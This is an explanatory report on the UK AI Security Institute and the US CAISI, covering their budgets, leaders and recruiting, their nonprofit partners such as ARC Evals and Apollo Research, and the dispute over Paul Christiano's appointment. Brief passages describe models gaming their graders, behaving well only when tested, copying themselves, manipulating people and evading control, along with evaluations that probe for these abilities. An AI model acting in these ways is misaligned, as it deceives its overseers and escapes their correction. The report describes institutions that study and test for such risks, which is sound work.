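# Safety-community researchers at the UK and US AI safety institutes

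## What are the UK and US AI institutes, and who counts as a safety-community researcher?

The AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the United States are small government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Both began in November 2023 as an "AI Safety Institute" and have since changed names. Some of the people who built them had already spent years researching the dangers of advanced AI outside government, at charities or at the companies whose models the institutes test. Estimates of how many such people there were, and of how far their ideas shaped the two programmes, depend a good deal on who is counted.

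### How each body began

Dunlop recounts in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that Rishi Sunak's government created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in early 2023 to help make Britain a science and technology "superpower" by 2030. That spring, ministers set up a taskforce to study foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and in June they appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as its chair. By September it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, with "frontier" referring to the most capable models of the day. Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute as the taskforce's permanent successor at the international AI Safety Summit, which he hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023.

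The American institute dates from the same week. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and the Commerce Department placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, Biden directed the institute's creation, in part to carry out duties the order gave the department. NIST is a measurement and standards agency. Its scientists write test methods and guidelines that companies mostly adopt by choice, and the new institute took the same approach.

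The two institutes shared a name until February 2025 and the abbreviation AISI until June 2025, so writers usually put "UK" or "US" before the abbreviation.

| Dates | Name | Place in government |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, until November | Frontier AI Taskforce (at first Foundation Model Taskforce) | DSIT |
| November 2023 to 14 February 2025 | AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) | DSIT |
| Since 14 February 2025 | AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | DSIT; Cabinet Office after July 2026 |
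| November 2023 to June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) | NIST |
| June 2025 to autumn 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | NIST |
| Since autumn 2026 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | NIST |

According to Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, DSIT attributed the British name change to a focus on serious risks with security implications. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first American name change, and both MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, and NIST (2025) noted that the body would stay within NIST. The exact date of the latest American name change is not public. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017), revised on 30 September 2026, uses the new wording, and by 8 November the Associated Press was reporting, in *Staff at U.S. Center for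 AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), that the centre had its old name "until recently". "Super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI in general and does not indicate how capable the models are.

Neither institute has its own statute, so a president or prime minister can rename, move or redirect it without asking the legislature for a new law. Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up DSIT on 22 July 2026 and moved the British institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the Prime Minister and the cabinet, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute's home page still placed it in DSIT in October. In July 2026, Transformer reported in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that Congress had not written the American centre's responsibilities into law, and that a pending bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would do so.

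### What they do, and what they cannot require

The core of the work is capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something dangerous. Testers might ask it to break into a practice computer network or help plan laboratory work with a pathogen, then compare the result with what people or earlier models achieve. If a developer lets them do this before the model's public release, it is called a pre-deployment test. In 2026 both institutes examined GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose trained parameters anyone can download. The British team found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier.

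Their wider programmes differ. The AI Security Institute lists research on cyber misuse, the safeguards that companies build into models, human influence and society's resilience, along with alignment, control and autonomy, which concern what a model might do on its own. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs the American centre to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", to comparisons of American and foreign systems, and to resisting what it considers burdensome regulation abroad. In March, a slide deck by NIST (2026) on the centre's focus areas covered the adoption of American AI, competition with China and security. Neither American list includes alignment, although the centre, under its newest name, has issued guidance through NIST on how developers should prepare for incidents during training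 and evaluation.

Neither institute can delay a release or compel a company to submit a model. UK AISI gets early access by arrangement with the developers. CAISI's terms of reference refer to "voluntary agreements", and according to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre. Other parts of the US government do have powers over AI models. In 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. By Transformer's account, CAISI was only peripherally involved in those decisions, even though its staff seem to have tested an Anthropic model days before it went offline.

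The institutes instead have expertise and the companies' willingness to act on their findings. In the safety documents they published for those same models, OpenAI and Anthropic credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities. Transformer found none credited to CAISI.

Legislators in both countries have asked whether this is enough. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) reproduces an October 2025 question in which a peer put the case for binding regulatory functions to the British government. In the Commons on 20 May 2026, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that the institute's pre-release analysis had not stopped Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over three million sexualised images, and asked whether the voluntary approach should be reviewed. According to Westminster Brief's record of the exchange, the minister answered that existing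 law covered a number of those cases and that conversations on further policy were under way. By 12 October, Narayan (2026) was promising to "legislate wherever necessary" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech he gave as AI minister. In Washington, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reported support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier developers but described the timing of any law as uncertain because of divided government. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported on 1 December, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, that one of the main bills was still being rewritten.

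### Money and staff

In June 2026 UK AISI reported funding of £66m per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. It also reported over £15m for grants to outside researchers and priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5bn. Narayan also spoke in October of "over a hundred" technical experts. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, attributes the institute's position to £240m the government granted it in 2025.

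Published figures for the American centre's funding differ mainly because of a loan. The Associated Press wrote in November 2026 that the centre receives $10m a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer had reported in July that the centre had about $15m that year, and that its British counterpart had almost six times as much. The Associated Press counted only the yearly allocation from Congress, while Transformer added $5m a year from a $10m loan, spread over two years. The centre borrowed that money from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for government computing.

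*UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News, October 2026) converted £120m to $161m. At that rate, £66m is roughly $89m, which is 5.9 times $15m and 8.9 times $10m. Transformer's ratio therefore fits, while "one-eighth" slightly overstates the American budget relative to the British one. The Associated Press did not print the British sum it used, so rounding or a lower estimate may explain the difference. The $15m figure is the better guide to what the centre can do this year, but the loan runs out, so $10m is the better guide to what it can plan on.

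The funding gap between the two institutes will probably grow. On 24 October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised UK AISI an additional £120m, and the Budget confirmed it a few days later, as Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported. The £120m is a one-off sum, so adding it to the yearly £66m would be misleading. In the US, the AI Security and Innovation Act would raise the centre's funding to $20m. A draft House bill would authorise $100m, but it was unlikely to pass in the Congress that sat in 2026.

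Headcounts are harder to establish. Transformer reported that the British institute had more than three times the staff of the American centre but gave no absolute numbers. If that ratio refers to technical staff, the American centre had around thirty people in mid-2026. If it refers to total staff, the estimate would be higher, because UK AISI also employs policy, operations and strategy teams.

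### The ideas and the communities

Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The problem arises because developers train a modern model by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. A model can earn the reward without learning what its developers intended. For example, it may learn to please whoever grades it, or to behave well only when it is being tested.

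Loss of control is the risk that AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or reverse. In its work on autonomy, UK AISI breaks this risk down into abilities that testers can look for, including carrying out AI research unaided, self-copying, manipulating people and evading attempts at control. British ministers have accepted the concern in principle. A statement to the UK Parliament about the renamed institute cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility that risks will come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. AI researchers disagree about how likely loss of control is, and the American centre's restriction to "demonstrable" risks largely excludes it.

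Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. It took shape around 2010, largely among Oxford philosophers such as William MacAskill and Toby Ord, who urged people to give to the charities with the best-proven effects. Global health and animal welfare remain large causes within it. One part of the movement gives priority to catastrophic risks from AI and has funded much of the nonprofit research on alignment.

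The rationalist community is the network around LessWrong, a forum that the writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009 to discuss how people reason badly and how they might reason better. Its members developed many early arguments about AI risk there, when few university departments were interested in the subject. Many people are both rationalists and effective altruists, but a person can be an effective altruist without ever thinking about AI, or a LessWrong regular without giving anything to charity.

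Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. Far more people may live in the future than are alive today, so proponents argue that even a small reduction in the chance of human extinction is worth a great deal. Critics reply that nobody can estimate such effects with any confidence and that the reasoning draws money away from people in need now. Someone who expects dangerous AI systems within twenty years has reason to worry for the sake of people already alive, whether or not they accept longtermism.

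Two nonprofits appear repeatedly in the history of both institutes. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, after leaving OpenAI, to do theoretical research on aligning future AI systems with human interests. He also started a group there, ARC Evals, led by Beth Barnes, which tested companies' models for dangerous abilities. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the group examined whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. Late in 2023, ARC Evals became a separate nonprofit called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), while ARC kept to theory. METR's work is more like that of the government institutes, since its staff test models from outside the company with the company's permission.

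### Four kinds of link

Nobody keeps a membership roll of the "safety community", and people use the phrase for anything from a job title to a set of beliefs. It is only informative about a given person if a source documents a link, and if one says which link it is. Four kinds matter for the two institutes:

- A post at an alignment nonprofit, such as ARC or METR.
- A post on a laboratory safety team, for instance at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Companies recruit widely for these teams, and a member may have no interest in any of the movements described above.
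- A documented public role in an effective-altruist or rationalist organisation, on its staff or its board or as its public advocate. Reading LessWrong or attending a conference is not a role.
- Funding from a philanthropy close to these movements, chiefly Coefficient Giving, which went by the name Open Philanthropy until late 2025. A grant usually ties an organisation to a funder, and it is weak evidence of what any one employee believes.

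Coefficient Giving is also the primary funder of the publication Transformer, which disclosed this in its article arguing for a stronger CAISI. The funding is a reason for some care with the article's judgements about what the centre deserves, but it does not undermine the budget figures, which the exchange-rate check supports.

Working on AI risk does not by itself make someone a safety-community researcher. Adam Beaumont, UK AISI's interim director, oversees research on loss of control and was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Neither job is evidence of a tie to the safety community.

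Two Americans show why these kinds of connection have to be kept separate. The Commerce Department appointed Christiano head of AI safety at US AISI in 2024, and its biography of him lists both a nonprofit post and a laboratory post. He founded ARC, and before that he led OpenAI's work on aligning language models. There he was one of the first to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's preferences between a model's answers to train it further. The biography does not mention effective altruism. Opponents of his appointment objected to his alleged ties to effective altruism, but neither job is evidence of such ties, so that claim needs separate evidence.

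Collin Burns, whom Transformer describes as a former Anthropic researcher, had a different problem. The White House removed him as head of CAISI in April 2026, four days after he started, in part because of the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. Labeling both men "effective altruists" would make his removal look like a judgment on that movement, when the reported grievance was with his former employer.

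## Which safety researchers led and staffed the UK institute?

Two of the UK institute's leaders up to early 2025 came from AI companies, where they had worked on the risks of future AI systems. Geoffrey Irving had run alignment teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung had run governance work at OpenAI. The rest of the senior team came from investment, universities, the civil service and research on the social harms of AI. Some of the early research staff came from alignment nonprofits, several of which worked with the Taskforce from outside in 2023.

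### The senior posts

| Person | Post | Previous work |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair from June 2023 | Technology investment |
| Yarin Gal | Research director from September 2023 | Machine learning at Oxford |
| David Krueger | Research director in late 2023 | Deep learning and alignment at Cambridge |
| Oliver Ilott | Director from September 2023 | Civil service, most recently in Downing Street |
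| Jade Leung | Joined October 2023; chief technology officer by May 2024 | Governance at OpenAI |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Research director in late 2023 | Humane Intelligence; earlier, Twitter |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director, announced February 2024 | Cognitive neuroscience at Oxford |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, started April 2024 | Alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind |

Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State for DSIT. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023), he wrote that the department had employed one frontier AI researcher when he arrived. This was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had put his PhD on hold in April to join DSIT and advised the Secretary of State, Michelle Donelan. Hogarth and Rajkumar began hiring for the Taskforce in July.

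Gal and Ilott had joined by September. Gal became research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford, where he headed a machine-learning group. Ilott took charge of the civil service team. He had led the Prime Minister's domestic private office and, before that, the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team and teams working on Brexit. None of the jobs Hogarth listed for him involved AI. Hogarth praised his ability to recruit and build teams.

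Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, led a research group on deep learning and alignment. In September Hogarth wrote that Krueger would work with the Taskforce as it planned its research before the Bletchley summit, but gave him no title. In an interview that the University of Cambridge (2023) published on 1 November, Krueger called himself a research director in the Taskforce. *David Krueger*, a later biography from the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, lists the same post. He held it for a few months at most, and by February 2024 he was returning to academic work and to advocacy on AI safety.

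Krueger is also hard to classify if the safety community is defined by jobs. In *David Krueger*, a profile on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, he wrote that he entered the field because he worried about advanced AI's effects on society, particularly existential risk. None of the early leaders stated that concern more directly. But he worked at a university, so "academic alignment researcher" describes him accurately without specifying his affiliations.

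Leung joined in October 2023. At OpenAI she had led work on the governance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term for AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce's *Second progress report* (2023), she had focused on frontier AI regulation, international governance and safety protocols for future generations of systems. She had also written an Oxford doctoral thesis on AI governance. Her title at the institute was chief technology officer, but her background was in governance. Her work at OpenAI connected her to the laboratory's safety work, though not to its alignment research.

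The Taskforce announced Chowdhury, a specialist in the social harms of AI, in the same month. She was chief executive and co-founder of Humane Intelligence, and had led Twitter's machine learning ethics, transparency and accountability team. That summer she had led work on a large public red-teaming event, where participants tried to make AI models misbehave.

Irving has the most direct link to alignment research of anyone on the senior team. *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) announced his appointment that February. At OpenAI he had led the Reflection Team, which worked on AGI safety and aligning language models, and at Google DeepMind the Scalable Alignment Team. He had also co-led a Google Brain team that trained neural networks to prove theorems. Other researchers know him best for debate, an alignment method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides so that a less capable judge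 can find the truth. Hogarth recalled a potential recruit telling him in July 2023 that the Taskforce might get some good people but perhaps never someone like Irving.

Summerfield's appointment came in the same announcement. He was a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford who had started collaborating with DeepMind when it was a small start-up, and he came to lead research on AI's effects on society. Hogarth also said in the February report that Krueger and Chowdhury were leaving. Much as before, the institute had one research director who specialised in alignment and one who specialised in social effects, but the alignment director was now a senior figure from industry instead of an academic who had come to help set things up.

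The AI Security Institute's *Team* page, which predates the institute's change of name, lists all eight of these people except the two who left. Ilott was still director and Leung still chief technology officer in November 2024, when they reviewed the institute's work in *Our First Year*.

Another senior figure from the safety community, Paul Christiano, sat on the expert advisory board. He was the only one of its seven initial members whose listed jobs included work at an alignment nonprofit or on a laboratory alignment team. Three others held national security posts, including the director of GCHQ, and the rest were Yoshua Bengio, the entrepreneur Matt Clifford and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising doctor. Christiano's nonprofit, ARC, housed ARC Evals, one of the Taskforce's first partners. Hogarth wrote that all appointments would follow DSIT's normal conflict-of-interest policy, but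 did not discuss Christiano's case.

### The research staff

There is less evidence about the staff under the directors. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's September 2023 report, Hogarth listed Microsoft, DeepMind and three safety organisations as places where team members had gained experience. The three were Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit; the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI; and the Center for Human Compatible AI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The list shows that some of the earliest staff came from the safety community, but not how many. Hogarth's wording could cover anything from a permanent job to a short placement.

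Hogarth measured the team's growth by adding up its members' years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from 3 in June 2023 to 50 in September, 150 at the end of October and 168 in January 2024. This is an odd measure, since one veteran counts for as much as several recent graduates, and it gives no hint of where people had worked. Head counts are more useful:

- In February 2024 Hogarth reported 23 technical researchers and a target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* attributed slightly different figures to DSIT, a team of 24 that the department aimed to triple.
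- In May 2024 the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) put the number at more than 30.

If the February head count and the January experience total cover the same people, the average researcher had about seven years in the field, so the early team was fairly senior.

None of these counts divides the staff by previous employer. The AI Security Institute has mentioned "senior alumni from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford" and, more recently, staff experience in industry, academic and nonprofit laboratories. It is therefore unknown what share came from alignment nonprofits or company safety teams, or whether they made up most of the technical staff.

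The team leads' career histories are also hard to trace. Joseph Bloom led work on model transparency and Benjamin Hilton on alignment, both close to the safety community's main interests. But the institute's team web page covers only the most senior people, and the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) lists contributors, including Bloom, without career histories.

### How the institute recruited

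Hogarth said the Taskforce's hardest challenge had been persuading leading AI researchers to join the government. Pay in the field had risen sharply, and AI companies could also offer prestige and the chance to learn from the best people. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote in October 2023.

Even so, the institute paid far more than an ordinary civil service grade would allow. It placed technical jobs outside the government's pay framework for digital and data specialists, saying they required deep expertise in frontier AI, and added a "technical talent allowance" to the base salary. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, a copy of one vacancy notice, lists a package of £145,000 at the highest level, made up of £68,770 in base salary and £76,230 in allowance. Two levels down, the package was £105,000 to £115,000, including a base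 salary of £55,805. AISI's *Research Director* vacancy notice gave a general range of £105,000 to £145,000 for senior technical staff and allowed for higher pay for the director. Recruits had to stay for at least twelve months, and the institute was open to secondments, in which a person works there while still employed by another organisation.

By 2026 DSIT was offering a salary of £230,000 for the institute's top research job (*Chief Research Officer*), compared with £100,000 for the head of the whole institute (*Director AISI*). The department evidently expected technical leaders to have much better offers elsewhere than managers would.

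The other obstacle was the slow pace of fair and open competitions for government jobs, which the Civil Service Commission regulates. The institute worked with the Commission on a process that used approved exceptions. In the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), Leung credited this process with allowing the institute to compete for "highly technical, globally sought-after talent". As a safeguard, the Commission publishes every exception it approves at Pay Band 2, a senior grade, and above. It regarded the pilot as a success and has extended the approach to other organisations.

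However, many jobs went through ordinary recruitment channels. In a January 2024 list of vacancies republished by Wired-Gov, the institute directed applicants for research scientist, engineering and other jobs to the government's Civil Service Jobs site. The Taskforce had earlier advertised for engineers on LinkedIn, as Computer Weekly reported, and used an online form for expressions of interest.

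In May 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Its main stated reasons were to work closely with the American institute and to "tap global talent". The office also let researchers in California join the British government without moving to London.

News of the jobs also spread among effective altruists and rationalists. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, shared news of more than twenty openings, and a LessWrong user reposted the September 2023 report as *Frontier AI Taskforce first progress report*, including its appeal for applicants. These posts show that members of both communities took an interest, but they are poor evidence that the institute deliberately recruited through them, because it was advertising widely and anyone can share a public notice.

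Hogarth gave better evidence of informal help. After a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2023, he wrote that AI researchers had been telling people in their networks to join the Taskforce, and that others had used their goodwill with company leaders to promote its work. He thanked an "emerging international network of people who take this technology seriously". He named nobody and did not connect the network with effective altruism or LessWrong. But in a field with few experienced people, recommendations between colleagues probably favoured candidates whom safety researchers already knew.

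### Why Irving left a laboratory

Irving wrote *Why I joined AISI* in October 2024, six months after he started. It is the fullest account of what attracted a safety researcher to the job.

Irving still considered direct technical work on AI safety critically important, and he expected good solutions to emerge given enough time. He worried that there might not be enough, because theoretical and experimental safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI itself. Every existing technique still had major conceptual or empirical milestones to reach before anyone could rely on it, and researchers had known about many of the problems for years. If so, making the risks and remaining uncertainties public is valuable in its own right, because governments can then make informed decisions before the technical answers arrive. Irving thought that most people at AI companies meant well but that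 market forces pressed them to put speed ahead of caution. He believed that governments had a key role in helping developers coordinate on safer choices, and that a race between developers was avoidable.

Irving also asked where one more researcher would matter most. He thought all of safety research was short of people, but that technical work close to policy was shorter still, especially of senior researchers. He consulted widely before deciding, and all but one of the people he spoke to thought the institute was the better choice. He partly accepted the objection that safety staff who leave are a loss to the companies building the systems. He wrote that it would be bad if every technical safety researcher moved into work near policy, and claimed only that more of them should.

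Irving's remaining reason was personal. Safety work inside a company can also speed up AI progress, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably tends to make it a better product. He thought the arguments for doing such work anyway were correct in many cases, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day". He wrote that it was a relief to be doing work he was confident was good overall.

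The essay appeared on the institute's own website and ends with an invitation to apply, so some enthusiasm is to be expected. Irving had already made its central argument when the institute announced his appointment in February 2024. He told the press then that companies, government and civil society had to be able to coordinate as AI grew more powerful, and that this required "deep capability within government". The essay does not mention effective altruism or longtermism. Effective altruists often ask, as he does, where an extra person does the most good, but economists ask this too, and his documented links are to two companies' safety teams.

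His account also suggests that senior recruits had some freedom to choose their work. While he was deciding whether to join, he asked what he would work on if others already had evaluations covered. Someone asked him what he thought, and he filled a whiteboard with topics. He later spent most of his time on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough in a stated setting.

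### Working through outside groups

The Taskforce could not hire a full research team in the eight weeks between its first progress report and the Bletchley summit. So it also enlisted outside organisations, and by 30 October 2023 it had announced eleven partners. Four of these worked mainly on alignment or on catastrophic risks from AI:

- ARC Evals was to help assess risks "just beyond the frontier" before the summit.
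- Redwood Research was to help with the same agenda, although Hogarth at first described the Taskforce as "engaging with" its team, which suggests a looser arrangement.
- The Center for AI Safety, under Dan Hendrycks, was to help the Taskforce work with the wider scientific community.
- Apollo Research, only a few months old, specialised in deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. It advised on the possible loss of human control over AI.

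The other seven partners had different specialities. RAND is a long-established policy research nonprofit. The Collective Intelligence Project, which develops new ways of governing technology, lent its two co-founders to design tests of social effects, and OpenMined builds open-source tools for sharing access to data and models. Heidy Khlaaf led the Taskforce work of Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity company, and had previously led the safety evaluation of Codex, a model that writes computer code, at OpenAI. IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023) reported the addition of Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty, whose contracts dealt with how far AI could improve people's abilities in specialised fields. By February 2024 the institute had more than twenty partners, including Fuzzy Labs, Pattern Labs and FutureHouse.

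In September 2023 DSIT agreed a £487,325 contract with Faculty (*AI Safety Research Services*, 2023). The government's procurement register, Contracts Finder (2024), records £255,600 for Trail of Bits to evaluate AI guardrails at the start of 2024. It also records an extension that raised the value of a contract with Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, from £155,012 to £232,518. That contract was for writing sets of test tasks between January and March 2024. Together, the two companies received about three times as much from these awards as the nonprofit. All three were direct awards, without open competition. In *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’)* (2024), DSIT justified the Rethink Priorities award by saying that, for technical reasons, no other supplier could do the work.

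That contract was quite possibly for Apollo's work. Apollo Research (2024) reported in May that the institute had contracted it to build tests for deception. Apollo was then a fiscally sponsored project of Rethink Priorities, an arrangement in which an established charity receives money and handles legal matters for a younger group. However, the notice does not mention Apollo, and Rethink Priorities could have done the work itself.

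Philanthropists had already paid for much of the expertise that the government was now using, and government work did not replace their grants. Future of Life Institute's *Alignment Research Center* (2023) records a recommended grant of $1,401,000 for ARC's evaluations team in July 2023, two months before the Taskforce named the team as a partner. Apollo had received support from Open Philanthropy in June 2023, and Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* records a further $2,178,700. By May 2024 Apollo had seven philanthropic sources of funding and two commercial contracts, and it had grown from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (December 2024) reports an expanded partnership with the British institute, but Apollo's leaders were still spending much of their time on fundraising.

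The institute later made larger and more formal arrangements. In October 2024 it awarded £2.3m to the company Smarter Society to administer a fund for outside evaluations, according to Contracts Finder (2025), and it also opened a bounty for new tests. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records a contract with Rethink Priorities UK worth up to £5m. The contract attracted eighteen bids, which were scored 70% on quality, 20% on price and 10% on social value. The department did not disclose which of the charity's projects would carry out the research. Rethink Priorities had earlier received a small direct award, but its success in this competition weakens any suggestion that personal connections alone explain the institute's use of such groups.

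## Which safety researchers joined the US institute, and why was Paul Christiano's appointment disputed?

Paul Christiano was the only one of the seven members of the US institute's first executive team who had worked in alignment research. The others came from the White House, NIST itself, other federal agencies and universities. In March 2024, before the Commerce Department had announced his appointment, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that NIST staff were threatening to resign over it because of his links to effective altruism and longtermism. Staff reportedly objected both to his beliefs and to the way the department was hiring him. His career also raises a separate concern that he might favour groups he had founded.

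### The leadership team of 2024

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named the institute's first two leaders in February 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the director, was a lawyer who advised President Biden on economic policy. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, she had been a driving force behind the domestic parts of his executive order on AI, including those on competition, privacy and worker protection. Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, was a senior NIST scientist who had led the work on the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing AI's risks to people and organisations.

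On 16 April Raimondo added five more people:

- Christiano became head of AI safety.
- Adam Russell became chief vision officer. He was a social anthropologist who had spent over a decade managing research programmes for the American military and intelligence services, and he directed the AI division of an institute at the University of Southern California.
- Mara Quintero Campbell became acting chief operating officer and chief of staff. She was a lawyer who had managed internal operations for 300 staff at another Commerce Department agency.
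- Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford University who writes on ethics and technology, became senior adviser and took charge of relations with civil society.
- Mark Latonero became head of international engagement. He had been deputy director of the White House office that coordinates federal work on AI, and before that he had helped with NIST's risk framework.

Christiano was the only one of the seven whose official biography listed a post at an alignment nonprofit or on a laboratory safety team. Latonero had advised the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups but is not an alignment organisation. The UK institute had put people from AI companies in two of its top jobs, while the US institute's director and chief technology officer both came from inside government. The two announcements cover only executives, so they do not show how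 many of the researchers who later worked under Christiano came from the safety community.

The Commerce Department wrote that Christiano would "design and conduct tests of frontier AI models", focusing on capabilities of concern to national security. He would also advise on how to run such evaluations and how to reduce the risks identified. His NIST staff page, *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), describes the job in the same terms. Although his title was "head of AI safety", the description did not include alignment research.

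Some people in the alignment field who thought well of Christiano wondered whether NIST was the right place for him. One argued online that the agency sets standards for well-understood, objective matters, whereas alignment researchers had not yet agreed on basic concepts. He or she suggested that a research agency such as the Pentagon's DARPA might suit that work better. Others answered that finding out what a model can do is different from aligning it. They thought outside groups could invent the tests and a standards body could then turn them into explicit requirements. A physicist in the same discussion added that measurement science is more creative than outsiders suppose.

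### Christiano's career before government

Christiano studied mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and earned a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company.

The Commerce Department credited Christiano with launching "a leading initiative" in outside testing of frontier models, a reference to ARC Evals, now METR. He was less involved in its daily work than this might suggest. According to PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR*, a collection of the group's announcements, he kept working on theory after ARC hired Barnes in 2022.

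He also held a position at Anthropic that both official biographies omit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists him among the first five members of a body that helps govern the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it choose and remove some of Anthropic's directors. That power was to grow in stages until the trust elected a majority of the board, within four years. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after a year-long search, and the company says they have no financial stake in its success.

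Christiano left the trust in April 2024 to take the government post, according to the online essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. His role there was a more concrete conflict than any philosophical sympathy, because he was about to test frontier models for the government and had helped oversee one of the companies whose models the institute would want to examine. Resigning removed the formal conflict, but not any trust or goodwill he had built up there.

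### The threatened resignations

In March, VentureBeat cited at least two unnamed people with "direct knowledge of the situation" who said that NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. The staff feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism could compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity. One source alleged that his hiring had been rushed and that nobody had known until that day. VentureBeat also reported, again without naming a source, that Raimondo herself had chosen him.

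The effective altruist label was damaging in early 2024. Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known donor, was in jail after the collapse of his cryptocurrency exchange FTX. VentureBeat noted that many people considered effective altruism cult-like. It also reported a more substantial criticism, one with obvious appeal at a measurement agency, that concern about extinction draws attention away from harms people can already measure, such as biased systems, misinformation and ordinary cybersecurity failures.

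VentureBeat described Christiano as "known for his ties" to the effective altruism movement, but did not cite a post, grant or publication. Philanthropists had funded ARC, and one of his fellow trustees at Anthropic, Zach Robinson, was interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity that houses effective-altruist projects. Neither fact amounts to a role in the movement. A reader could reasonably suspect that Christiano sympathized with it, but the article gave little evidence of how strongly.

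The one commentator it named was Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that works on science policy. He called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the specific tasks that Biden's order had given NIST on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But he also understood the scientists' apprehension. NIST was used to methodical, well-grounded measurement, he said, and testing general-purpose models for hypothetical risks was "uncharted territory". He hoped that Raimondo would weigh the loss and reconsider if the appointment did drive away some of the agency's best scientists.

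Effective altruists who discussed the article online doubted its sourcing. One pointed out that VentureBeat had not said its sources worked at NIST, and another inferred that they probably did not, since the article would have mentioned it if they did. Someone else replied that a source inside NIST might have asked the reporter to leave that out for fear of being identified. Readers also asked how many people had threatened to leave. The article relied on two sources and did not give a number, so a sceptical reader could conclude that only those two were discontented. One commenter, however, thought the story was more likely than not to be broadly correct.

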